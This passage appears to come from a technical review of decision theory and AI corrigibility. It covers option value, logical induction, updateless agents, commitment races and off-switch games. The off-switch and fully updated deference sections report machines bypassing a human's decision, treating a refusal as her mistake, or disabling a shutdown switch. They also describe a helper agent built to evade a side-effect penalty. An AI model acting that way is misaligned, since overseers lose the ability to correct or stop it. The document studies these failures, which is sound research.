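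Financial hedging does not remove the advantage of waiting. Pindyck considers a firm that builds a widget factory now and sells widgets in advance on a futures market to protect itself against a fall in price. This makes the firm's profit more predictable but leaves its expected value unchanged, so waiting is still better. The futures contract offsets losses from a low price by giving up gains from a high one, whereas waiting lets the firm avoid building if the price falls.

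### Keeping options open

The value of keeping an option open depends only on what the agent would do with it once better informed. Fisher notes that in his model, the right to postpone has value only because the agent will learn something by waiting. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis likewise requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn before an analyst adds quasi-option value.

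A simple penalty for every lost option would therefore sometimes lead to bad decisions. It would discourage the firm from building a factory for 1,000, even though the firm would want it at either price. It would also fail to count the options that an agent loses by waiting, such as a patent that expires.

The value of waiting also depends on how well the firm decides later. Suppose there is a probability m that its managers will misread the market next year, so that they build if the price has fallen and don't build if it has risen. Waiting is then worth about 773 − 1,000m, which is less than the 600 from building now if m is above 17 percent. If the managers have become so attached to the project that they will build whatever the price, waiting is worth only 545. In either case the firm should build now, because it can't expect its managers to use the option well enough to justify the delay.

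## Proofs about agents that learn by reasoning or commit before learning

An agent can reduce its logical uncertainty just by thinking, as the folder agent does when it works through scripts it already has. It makes no new observation, unlike a firm that waits a year and learns a price it could not have worked out beforehand, so the results about evidence do not directly apply.

### Why conditionalization does not cover thinking

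Suppose somebody asks an agent whether 7,387 is prime. About 28 percent of numbers near that size ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are prime, so 0.28 seems a sensible credence for an agent with no time to calculate. A minute later, after trying some divisors, it finds that 7,387 is 83 × 89, and its credence falls to zero.

Conditionalization can't represent that minute of calculation, because the ordinary rules of probability would have made the agent certain from the start that 7,387 is not prime. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) trace this to the rule that if one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

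The usual Dutch book arguments lead to the same requirement. A bookmaker who has factored 7,387 can sell the agent a 28-cent ticket that pays $1 if the number is prime, and be certain to keep the money. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant and colleagues cite the philosopher Ellery Eells for the observation that only an agent that knew every logical fact could be safe from such bets. Their own, weaker standard allows an agent to lose some bets to people who have calculated further, but nobody with a practical method should be able to win from it without limit.

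### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction treats an agent's credences as prices. For every sentence in a formal language, there is a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day, the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for each ticket and must buy or sell at that price.

Meanwhile, a slow and reliable process proves theorems. For example, by day n it might have listed every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The agent has to set good prices long before the proofs appear.

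Traders look at the prices so far and place orders. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate what a trader's cash and tickets are worth each day under every assignment of truth and falsehood that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit. Suppose the agent always charges 50 cents for a ticket on "1 + 1 = 2", and the proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one ticket a day risks at most $5 before the proof and then gains 50 cents a day forever.

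The prices form a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Selling the agent one bad ticket on 7,387 is not exploitation. But if the agent priced "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents for every n, a trader could sell it a ticket on each digit and make about 20 cents per ticket on average. If no efficient method can predict the digits, a logical inductor's prices for these sentences approach 10 cents.

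Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard. The program lists all the efficiently computable traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines them into one trader that gives less weight to those further down the list. Each day it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing, however the facts turn out. The permitted gain halves every day, so the total never reaches $1. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with prices.

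The same method of imagining a trader shows that the price of a sentence must eventually settle. If it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. The method also shows that, in the limit, the prices obey the ordinary rules of probability.

### What a logical inductor expects to believe later

A logical inductor can also set prices for sentences about its own prices. If φ(n) is a sequence of sentences that a program can write out efficiently, and f(n) is a suitable later day, then

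price of φ(n) today ≈ today's expected value of the price of φ(n) on day f(n),

where the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. This is the martingale property for an agent that learns by thinking.

That result alone would allow the agent to think its later prices were badly informed. The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, for any probability p,

credence in φ now, given that the later credence in φ will be above p, is at least p.

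The agent's probability for a sentence, given that it will later be more than 95 percent sure of it, is at least 0.95, even if it now finds the sentence improbable. Like Total Trust, the theorem uses a threshold and does not require the agent to adopt an exact later probability. A related theorem covers quantities. In cases where the agent will later value a bundle of goods at more than 70 cents, its present estimate of the bundle's worth matches the estimate it expects to have then.

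The exact theorem replaces "above p" with a softer condition, because a sharp cutoff would make the theorem false. Consider a sentence S that is true exactly when the agent's price for S next week is below 50 cents. If next week's price is 50 cents or more, S is false, so the agent's credence in S conditional on such a price should be 0, not 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore weight each case by an amount that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price passes the threshold. The price of a sentence like S ends up so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. If the agent supposes only that the later price will be very close to 50 cents, its credence in S is about 0.5. The agent can therefore trust its later beliefs in general and still expect to do better than them on paradoxes like this one.

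These guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. It also makes no decisions, including what to think about next. The folder agent could learn from these theorems that it should trust its later view of the scripts, but not whether reading them for another hour is worth the delay.

### Trusting a successor one cannot predict

An agent that leaves a choice to its later self has to trust that self's actions as well as its beliefs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to planning a drive to a new city, where the driver chooses a route in advance and relies on handling the details along the way. Vingean reflection is the problem of justifying such trust when the later self, or a successor that the agent builds, is more capable than the agent, so the agent cannot predict in detail what it will do.

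Standard decision theory leaves out the problem because it assumes that an agent knows every logical fact. An agent that knows its successor will choose rationally can therefore already work out what the successor will choose.

An agent might instead take an action only after proving it safe. Its successor will follow the same rule and use the same axioms, but will have more time to search for proofs. Since the agent can't check each of the successor's future actions, it needs a general argument that the successor will act only on what it has proved and that whatever it proves is true.

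The second half of that argument is the difficulty. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, concerns systems of axioms strong enough to describe their own proofs. If such a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can already prove P. With □P standing for "P is provable",

□(□P → P) → □P.

An agent that could prove that all its own proofs are sound could prove that if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1 is true. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove 0 = 1, and from that it could prove any action safe. So an agent cannot fully endorse its own standard of proof without becoming inconsistent, a limit called the Löbian obstacle. The agent could still prove the soundness of a successor with suitably weaker axioms, but then each generation would have to be weaker than the one before.

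Letting an agent trust its later self without an argument leads to the opposite failure. Suppose an agent has to back up a disk once, on any day it likes. Each day it trusts itself to do the job tomorrow, so it puts the job off and never backs up the disk. It never reaches a day when it can tell that its trust was misplaced. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox.

Löb's theorem also leads to a case where reasoning for longer results in a worse choice. An agent can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof of what each choice would bring, takes the $5 if it can prove that this would bring more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If P were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true because the agent would get $5. The second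 half would be true because the agent would not take the $10, and logicians count an if-then sentence as true when its first part is false. So a proof of P would make P true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this, so by Löb's theorem they also prove P. An agent that searches long enough therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5, while one that stops early takes the $10.

The outcome here depends heavily on the $10 being the default. An agent that searches for any proof of what each choice yields, starting with the shortest, gets this simple case right. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the misleading proofs can also be short, and that the agent can find them first when the world is harder to predict.

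The known results on Vingean reflection, such as those in a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, are only partial solutions. Demski and Garrabrant report that these results cover limited kinds of agent, including satisficers, which accept any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best.

Assigning probabilities is another partial way around the obstacle. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from the axioms, even if that length grows as fast as any computable function. But its credence that no proof of any length does so stays below 1, so it never gives the blanket endorsement that Löb's theorem forbids. Nobody has yet turned this kind of trust into a general rule for handing decisions to a successor.

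### Choosing a policy before learning

An agent that completely trusts its later self can still do better by not letting that self choose. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after tails.

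Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the agent learns that the coin landed tails, paying costs it $100 and brings it nothing. An agent that conditionalizes on the toss and then maximizes expected utility will refuse. The predictor foresees this, so the agent wouldn't have received the $10,000 after heads either.

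The agent should commit before the toss even though its later self will know more and make no mistake about the facts. Ulysses, by contrast, had himself tied up because he expected to reason badly. Good's theorem doesn't apply to the agent's choice, because the prize depends on how the agent would respond to the information.

Demski and Garrabrant give a less fanciful example. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, so she wants Bob to think the card is low. Bob does best by stating what he believes. If Alice draws a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if Bob knows she shows low cards, he will infer that any card she hides is high.

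| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show only low cards | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Never show a card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

Alice should decide never to show her card, and keep to this even when the card is low.

An updateless agent does so without having to bind itself. It follows the policy it would have chosen before learning, even after it has learned more. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. If a policy π lists what the agent will do after each possible observation, the agent chooses the π that maximizes

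the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o if the agent follows π) × U(o),

where P is the agent's prior and U(o) is the utility of the outcome. The agent still observes the world and responds to it. In the folder example, its policy can be to delete the folder after one reply and archive it after another, and it will choose as an ordinary agent would, since the owner's reply doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do with it. The two kinds of agent differ when the result in one case depends on what the agent would do in another.

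Choosing a whole policy is also much harder than choosing an action. An agent with three possible responses to each of 20 messages has about 3.5 billion policies to compare. Demski and Garrabrant note that, under the theory, the earlier and less capable self has to make this harder choice.

### Commitment races

Commitments can also influence rivals. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or drive on. Alice plays against a rival who moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. She gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. If her policy is to swerve when he drives on, he will drive on and she will get −1. She does better with a policy of driving on whatever he does, because he will then swerve and she will get 0.

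Now suppose the rival has a probability p of being "crazy" and driving on regardless. Always driving on is then worth −10p to Alice, so it is her best policy if p is below 0.1. If p is 0.05, an updateless Alice will drive on even after seeing her rival do so. She then knows that he is crazy, because a normal rival would have swerved, and that she could prevent a crash by swerving. She drives on anyway because, in advance, always driving on was worth −0.5 and the alternative was worth −1.

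If both sides can commit, each has a reason to commit first, and therefore before thinking for long. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. They could instead promise to drop the demand if they discover a conflict. But a rival that knew about such a promise could make a high demand and wait for the other side to back down, so each still has a reason to make its commitment unconditional.

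An agent can remove the reward for committing first by sometimes refusing to give way. Suppose two parties must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing, and one has committed to demanding $8. If the other thinks $5 each is fair, it can accept with a probability just below 5/8. The demand then brings in slightly less than $5 on average, so the first party would have done better to ask for half. But if somebody makes the demand anyway, more than a third of the time both parties get nothing. The method also works poorly if the parties disagree about what is fair, and the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that even advanced AI systems might fail to agree on this.

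*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The paper still claims that if two sides' commitments overlap slightly, its proposed scheme can keep the conflict from escalating into disaster.

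The Center itself proposes making conflict less harmful without changing what anyone demands. The parties keep their original strategies but add a rule that if their demands clash, each will propose a less destructive way to settle the dispute, and they will adopt it if their proposals match. If a clash would have left each side with 10 and the milder settlement leaves each with 20, both gain, whatever they had demanded. The parties may still prefer different settlements, and making conflict less harmful may tempt them to demand more.

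In a related scheme, an agent adopts a substitute goal so that anyone who threatens it will target that goal instead of what it originally cared about. The Center thinks this may work only if the agent adopts the goal before making any other bargaining commitment. If so, an agent could lose the option by committing to its demands too early or by waiting too long to adopt the goal.

### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

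An updateless agent's policy covers only the possibilities in its prior. Suppose Alice decides always to drive on before it has occurred to her that a driver might be crazy. Then her rival drives on, and the idea occurs to her. If she ignores it and keeps to her policy, Macé and colleagues call her closed-minded, and she will crash if the rival is crazy.

An open-mindedly updateless agent instead asks what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it has now thought of, and follows the policy that this prior recommends. If Alice decides she should have considered the two types of driver equally likely, always driving on was worth −5, so she swerves. If she decides the prior probability of a crazy driver should have been 0.05, she still drives on. Revising her prior in this way is different from conditionalizing on what she has just seen.

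An open-minded updateless agent defers to what it will later be able to conceive of, but not to everything it will later observe. One reader objected that an agent loses value if it can revoke its commitments. In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, the proposal's defenders replied that the agent loses no expected value, judged by the prior it now thinks it should have had.

But rivals can exploit an open-minded agent. A normal driver may foresee that driving on will make Alice think of crazy drivers and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have made him swerve and got 0. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent can't both follow the policy that is best according to its revised prior and be immune to such manipulation. They would accept some exploitation in order to use the better prior. They leave open when an open-minded agent would want to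 make itself closed-minded, which it might do if rivals found a fixed policy easier to predict.

The proposal also needs a way to choose the revised prior. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, finds no satisfactory account of how credences should respond to newly conceived possibilities. One popular rule keeps the ratios between the old credences fixed, so a possibility that seemed twice as likely as another still does. Macé and colleagues note that the rule does not determine how much credence the new possibility should get, and that critics reject it as a general rule because a new idea can be evidence about the old possibilities.

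### How long to keep an old prior

Demski (2024), in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, argues that an agent may need to abandon its prior even if it hasn't thought of anything new. Suppose the predictor returns every week and asks for another $100, always based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, she would have paid $10,000 for each week in which she predicted that the agent would pay after tails. If paying was right the first time, the same calculation supports paying every week. After 100 weeks the agent has paid $10,000 for the sake of the heads case, though it has known from the start that the coin landed tails. In another version, a binary digit of pi replaces the coin, so the agent keeps paying for the sake of a case that was never logically possible.

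A broad prior makes the problem worse. Suppose an updateless agent began with a credence of 0.5 that it would find itself in a world of lizards who reward anyone who would refuse to pay the predictor on Earth. If the reward is worth $20,000, refusing was worth $10,000 in advance, while paying was worth only $2,475, half of $4,950. The agent will therefore refuse on Earth, even after it has seen that there are no lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, but an updateless agent with such a prior may keep acting on possibilities it has already ruled out.

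Demski considers a compromise in which the agent updates on everything, but only after a delay. With a one-year delay, the agent would keep paying for a year in the single-coin case and then stop. If the predictor tossed a new coin each week, the agent would still pay, because it would not yet have updated on the latest toss.

The main objection is that an agent that will ever update has a reason, judged by its current prior, to modify itself so that it never does. Demski replies that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would keep its own decision rule either, and that an agent with a broad prior might well notice the learning problem and modify itself to escape it. The case for never updating also assumes that the prior deserves to be trusted. Suppose the designers of an AI system want it to use human beliefs as its prior, but can't tell which of two candidates describes those beliefs.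 If one would lead to catastrophe, they would want the system to find out which is correct and then use it, rather than act forever on an even mixture of the two. Demski does not claim to know exactly which facts an agent should update on, and leaves open whether any broad prior would let a fully updateless agent both learn about its world and pay in counterfactual mugging.

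## Models and simulations of machines that wait for better information

A machine that serves a person may be uncertain about what she wants, and she may know this better than the machine does. Researchers have studied this in simple models where the machine can either act at once or leave the decision to her.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine with one possible action, worth U to the human it serves. The human knows U but cannot write her preferences down for the machine, which has only a probability distribution over U. The machine can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch the machine off.

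A rational human lets the machine act if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the expected value of U or 0, whichever turns out to be larger. A machine that does not wait gets the larger of E[U] and 0. The gain from waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is the value of learning whether U is positive, so it is never negative, for the same reason as in Good's theorem. The value is above zero whenever the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative.

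Suppose the folder agent cannot archive, asking carries no penalty, and the owner always decides correctly. Deleting is still worth +10 if nobody needs the folder and −100 if somebody does.

| Credence that somebody needs the folder | Best choice without asking | Let the owner decide | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 (do nothing) | 8 | 8 |
| 5% | 4.5 (delete) | 9.5 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 9.89 (delete) | 9.99 | 0.1 |

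The gain from asking shrinks as the agent becomes more confident that deleting is right. It never reaches zero while any doubt remains, but if the delay from asking lowers the payoff by 1, an agent with a credence of 0.1 percent that deleting is wrong should delete without asking.

The result depends on the human's decision being linked to U. If lightning might switch the machine off, the machine would learn nothing about whether its plan was good by waiting for the storm to pass. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues had tried to add a willingness to be switched off to an existing utility function. At best, this made the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. A machine in the off-switch game has a positive reason to leave the switch alone, because it treats being switched off as evidence that its plan was bad.

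In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) modeled a machine that estimates a human's utility from her choices, for example between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. They found that the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

### When the human makes mistakes

A machine that waits in the off-switch game lets the human decide, so it has to accept the human's mistakes, unlike the agent in Good's theorem, which can ignore what it learns.

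Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that the machine's choice then depends on five numbers. Let p be the probability that the action is good, g its average value if it is good, and b its average (negative) value if it is bad. Let r and s be the probabilities that the human decides correctly about a good action and a bad one. Waiting is worth

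p × r × g + (1 − p) × (1 − s) × b.

If the folder's owner is right 90 percent of the time and the agent's credence that somebody needs the folder is 20 percent, waiting is worth 7.2 − 2 = 5.2, which is less than 8 but still better than doing nothing. At a credence of 0.5 percent, waiting is worth 8.9 and deleting at once is worth 9.45, so the agent should bypass the owner. The two options are equally good at a credence of about 1.1 percent. Below that, the agent would still think deletion was better even after the owner refused.

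Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed instead that the human errs mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's distribution over U is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

σ² × (the average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with U) − |μ| × (the probability that she overrides the machine's best guess).

The first term is large when the machine is uncertain and the human's decisions follow U closely. The second is what the machine would lose if the human overrode it at random. In one example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge.

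Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that making a machine less certain than its evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait, but that the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An underconfident machine is worse at picking an action to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

### When each side knows something the other does not

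*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has code to delete them, and only the machine knows whether the code was written for version 1.0 (legacy code) or version 2.0 (modern code). All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

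| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the machine always waits. With version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The human and the machine do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits for her approval only when the code is modern. She can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and she allows it only on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, so even a perfectly rational human does best with a machine that sometimes acts without asking her.

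If the machine could tell the human which code it had, she could make the right choice every time, for an expected payoff of 2. In general, the machine can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. This holds even if neither of them knows all the facts.

Giving the human more information does not always make the machine defer more. Garber and colleagues prove this with a variant that has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two types of code.

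| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the machine should always wait. She will refuse if the digit is 1 and agree if it is 2, for an expected payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the machine should run type A code at once and wait only with type B. She can then infer from a request that the code is type B, so she can refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1. The expected payoff is 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the machine still always waited. Here, giving the human better information raises the expected payoff and makes the machine wait less.

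Letting the machine send short messages can have the same effect. In one family of examples, a single extra message changes the best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

The human and the machine share the same payoff in these games, but Garber and colleagues argue that a person could still object to being bypassed, because the payoff function may leave out part of what they care about. A machine that maximizes it may therefore still need stopping. Garber and colleagues leave open how often cases like these arise in practice. They also assume that asking the human doesn't reduce the payoff. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave had shown in 2022 that the original game's main results depend on this assumption.

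### Fully updated deference

A machine in the off-switch game defers because it is uncertain about its goal, so its reason to defer weakens as it learns. *Problem of Fully Updated Deference*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents this as an obstacle to controlling machines through such uncertainty. If humans know something about the goal that the machine does not, learning it by observing them is a better plan for the machine than deferring. Once the machine has learned this, it has no further reason to defer, and if the humans sometimes make mistakes, it has a reason not to.

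A machine that has learned what people want no longer needs correcting if its initial assumptions allowed for the truth. But a machine can also run out of useful evidence while it is still wrong. Suppose the folder agent assumes that deletion is worth either +4 or +10, depending on how much the owner values disk space. But the law requires her to keep the files, so deletion is actually worth −100. The agent is uncertain about U, but every value it considers is positive, so it expects no gain from waiting. If she refused, it would conclude that she had made a mistake.

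In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander illustrates the problem by imagining an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color but doesn't know what that color is. This uncertainty gives the AI a reason to ask people about colors, but no reason to ask whether they want the paperclips.

Designers could give the machine a broader prior, so that it always assigns some real probability to its plan being bad. The expected gain from waiting would then stay above zero if the human never erred, but it could still shrink below the loss from asking her or the expected loss from her errors.

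Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also reply, in passing, that a machine can know exactly what a person wants and still lack some fact that she has, which gives it a reason to let her stop it. This reason lasts only while she has such facts, and Garber and colleagues' result implies that a machine that can observe everything she observes never needs to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that in their model the human is the only source of information about her preferences. If there were others, the machine might disable its switch, consult them and then decide for itself. The game therefore gives a machine a good reason to defer while it is learning from people, but does not ensure that it will defer when its assumptions are wrong.

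### Why trial and error fails

The machine in the off-switch game starts with a probability distribution over what its action is worth. Many learning programs start with much less and find out what works by trying things, which is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't tell beforehand which is which. If it tries one to find out, it may never be able to use what it learns. But if it refuses to try anything new, it could miss the action that leads to Heaven.

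Learning theorists usually measure an agent's performance by its regret, the reward it misses compared with some better policy. An algorithm counts as successful if its average regret per step approaches zero. Most proofs that an algorithm succeeds assume that the agent can recover from any error, or that somebody regularly returns it to its starting point. Others compare the agent with the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent trapped in a permanently bad state performs perfectly, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

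### Asking a mentor

An agent can avoid this dilemma if it can ask somebody who knows which actions are safe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that faces a new situation at each of T steps and can either act or ask a mentor, who shows it what she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe (any irreparable harm), and the agent's chance of surviving all T steps is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities, because in real life people see only whether a disaster happened. It aims to be nearly as safe as the mentor while asking her about a shrinking share of situations.

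The agent also needs some way to apply her advice to new cases. The main assumption, called local generalization, is that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If x and x′ are two situations, then using in x the action that the mentor would take in x′ changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (the distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. A doctor's advice about a 3-millimeter spot on an X-ray, for example, should usually apply to a similar spot of 3.1 millimeters.

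Plaut and colleagues prove that even then, an agent that asks about a vanishing share of situations can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. For example, suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has its own safe action, and knowing one doesn't help the agent guess the others. The wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

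The positive result therefore also requires that the mentor follow a rule from a known class that an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. For some classes, the situations must also not be too concentrated in one region. The agent runs such an algorithm and checks its suggestion against the mentor's past advice. If she has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks her. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps each one from being very dangerous.

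The 2024 paper considers only safety, and an agent that avoids disaster may still achieve nothing. It ends with the question of whether an agent could also earn high reward in a world with irreversible actions and no second attempts. The 2025 paper proves that it can, under similar assumptions. Its proof divides the agent's regret into two parts. One comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same situation, and the other from earlier choices that led the agent into worse situations than hers. An agent that is reliably safe in the 2024 paper's sense keeps both parts small.

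Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantees scale with T as follows, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

| | Avoiding catastrophe (2024) | Earning reward (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Total shortfall compared with the mentor | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Number of questions | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

In the first case, the total extra risk of catastrophe approaches zero. In the second, the shortfall per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both approach zero, but this can happen extremely slowly. With one dimension and a million steps, the 2025 formula gives a share of about 3 percent. With ten dimensions it gives 53 percent, and reducing that to 10 percent would take 10²² steps.

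Plaut and colleagues accept that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem. Starting the agent with a set of recorded examples might greatly reduce the number of questions it asks. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the mentor, since an agent that matches a reckless mentor will be reckless too.

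This agent asks for advice when it recognizes that a situation is unfamiliar, so it does not need to calculate the value of information or know the probabilities of the possible outcomes. One of the aims is for it to stop asking as situations become familiar. The essay on fully updated deference treats much the same change as a danger. Here, however, the agent acts on its own based on advice about similar cases, as long as its measure of similarity is sound.

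### Penalties for closing off options

Before these results, researchers tried to make agents cautious by penalizing them for limiting what they could do later. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty called relative reachability in 2018. Let R(x; y) measure how easily an agent in state x can reach state y, from 0 if it cannot to 1 if it is already there. If s is the agent's current state and b is a baseline state for comparison, the penalty is

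the average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0).

The agent maximizes its task reward minus a multiple of a penalty for putting possible states out of reach. If half of all possible states contain a particular folder, deleting it makes those states unreachable and adds up to 0.5 to the penalty. Archiving the folder would add much less.

Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, and found that the choice of baseline mattered a great deal. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to take the sushi away, because eating it is irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. If it compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it rescues the vase, collects the reward and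 puts the vase back to be smashed. A stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, avoided both problems.

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli followed in 2019 with attainable utility preservation. Their agent has a set of auxiliary goals as well as its task. If Qᵢ(s, a) is how well it could pursue goal i after taking action a in state s, the penalty is

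the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|,

which they multiply by a constant and divide by a scaling factor before subtracting it from the task reward. The absolute value means that the agent pays for gaining abilities as well as for losing them.

This difference mattered in a gridworld with an off switch. Disabling the switch keeps options open, so relative reachability did not discourage it. Attainable utility preservation did discourage it, because avoiding shutdown greatly increases what the agent can achieve. The method gave the intended behavior in all five test worlds, even with randomly generated auxiliary goals. In 2020 Turner and colleagues used it in SafeLife, a much larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life, where it reduced side effects with a single random auxiliary goal.

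Both methods treat doing nothing as safe, which is wrong for an agent that is driving a car. The stepwise baseline also gives an agent little reason to undo its own delayed effects. Once the agent has opened a door that will let the wind break a vase, the baseline for later steps already includes the broken vase, so leaving the door open incurs no further penalty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2020 that an agent could build a helper that acts freely while holding the agent back, so that the agent's measured abilities barely change.

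A more basic limitation is that, unlike quasi-option value, neither penalty depends on whether the agent will learn anything. Both also count options that nobody is likely to want. Krakovna and colleagues began to address this second problem in 2020 by rewarding an agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks. In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments most goals make it optimal to keep options open, including the option of not being shut down. People may therefore be unable to correct an agent that keeps its own options open.

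### When information improves as options expire

*When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes the arrival of information directly in its model, called a maturing decision process. The agent goes through several stages, and at each new stage it knows more but some of its earlier options have expired. The model separates actions that are about to expire from persistent ones, which will still be available at the next stage.

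For the persistent actions, they compare three values:

- J(now) is the value of taking the best one immediately.
- J(delay) is the value of choosing one now but carrying it out at the next stage.
- J(adapt) is the value of waiting for the new information and then choosing.

The information gain is δ = J(adapt) − J(delay), which is never negative. The delay cost c is an upper limit on what the agent could lose by postponing any one of these actions. It follows that

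J(adapt) − J(now) ≥ δ − c.

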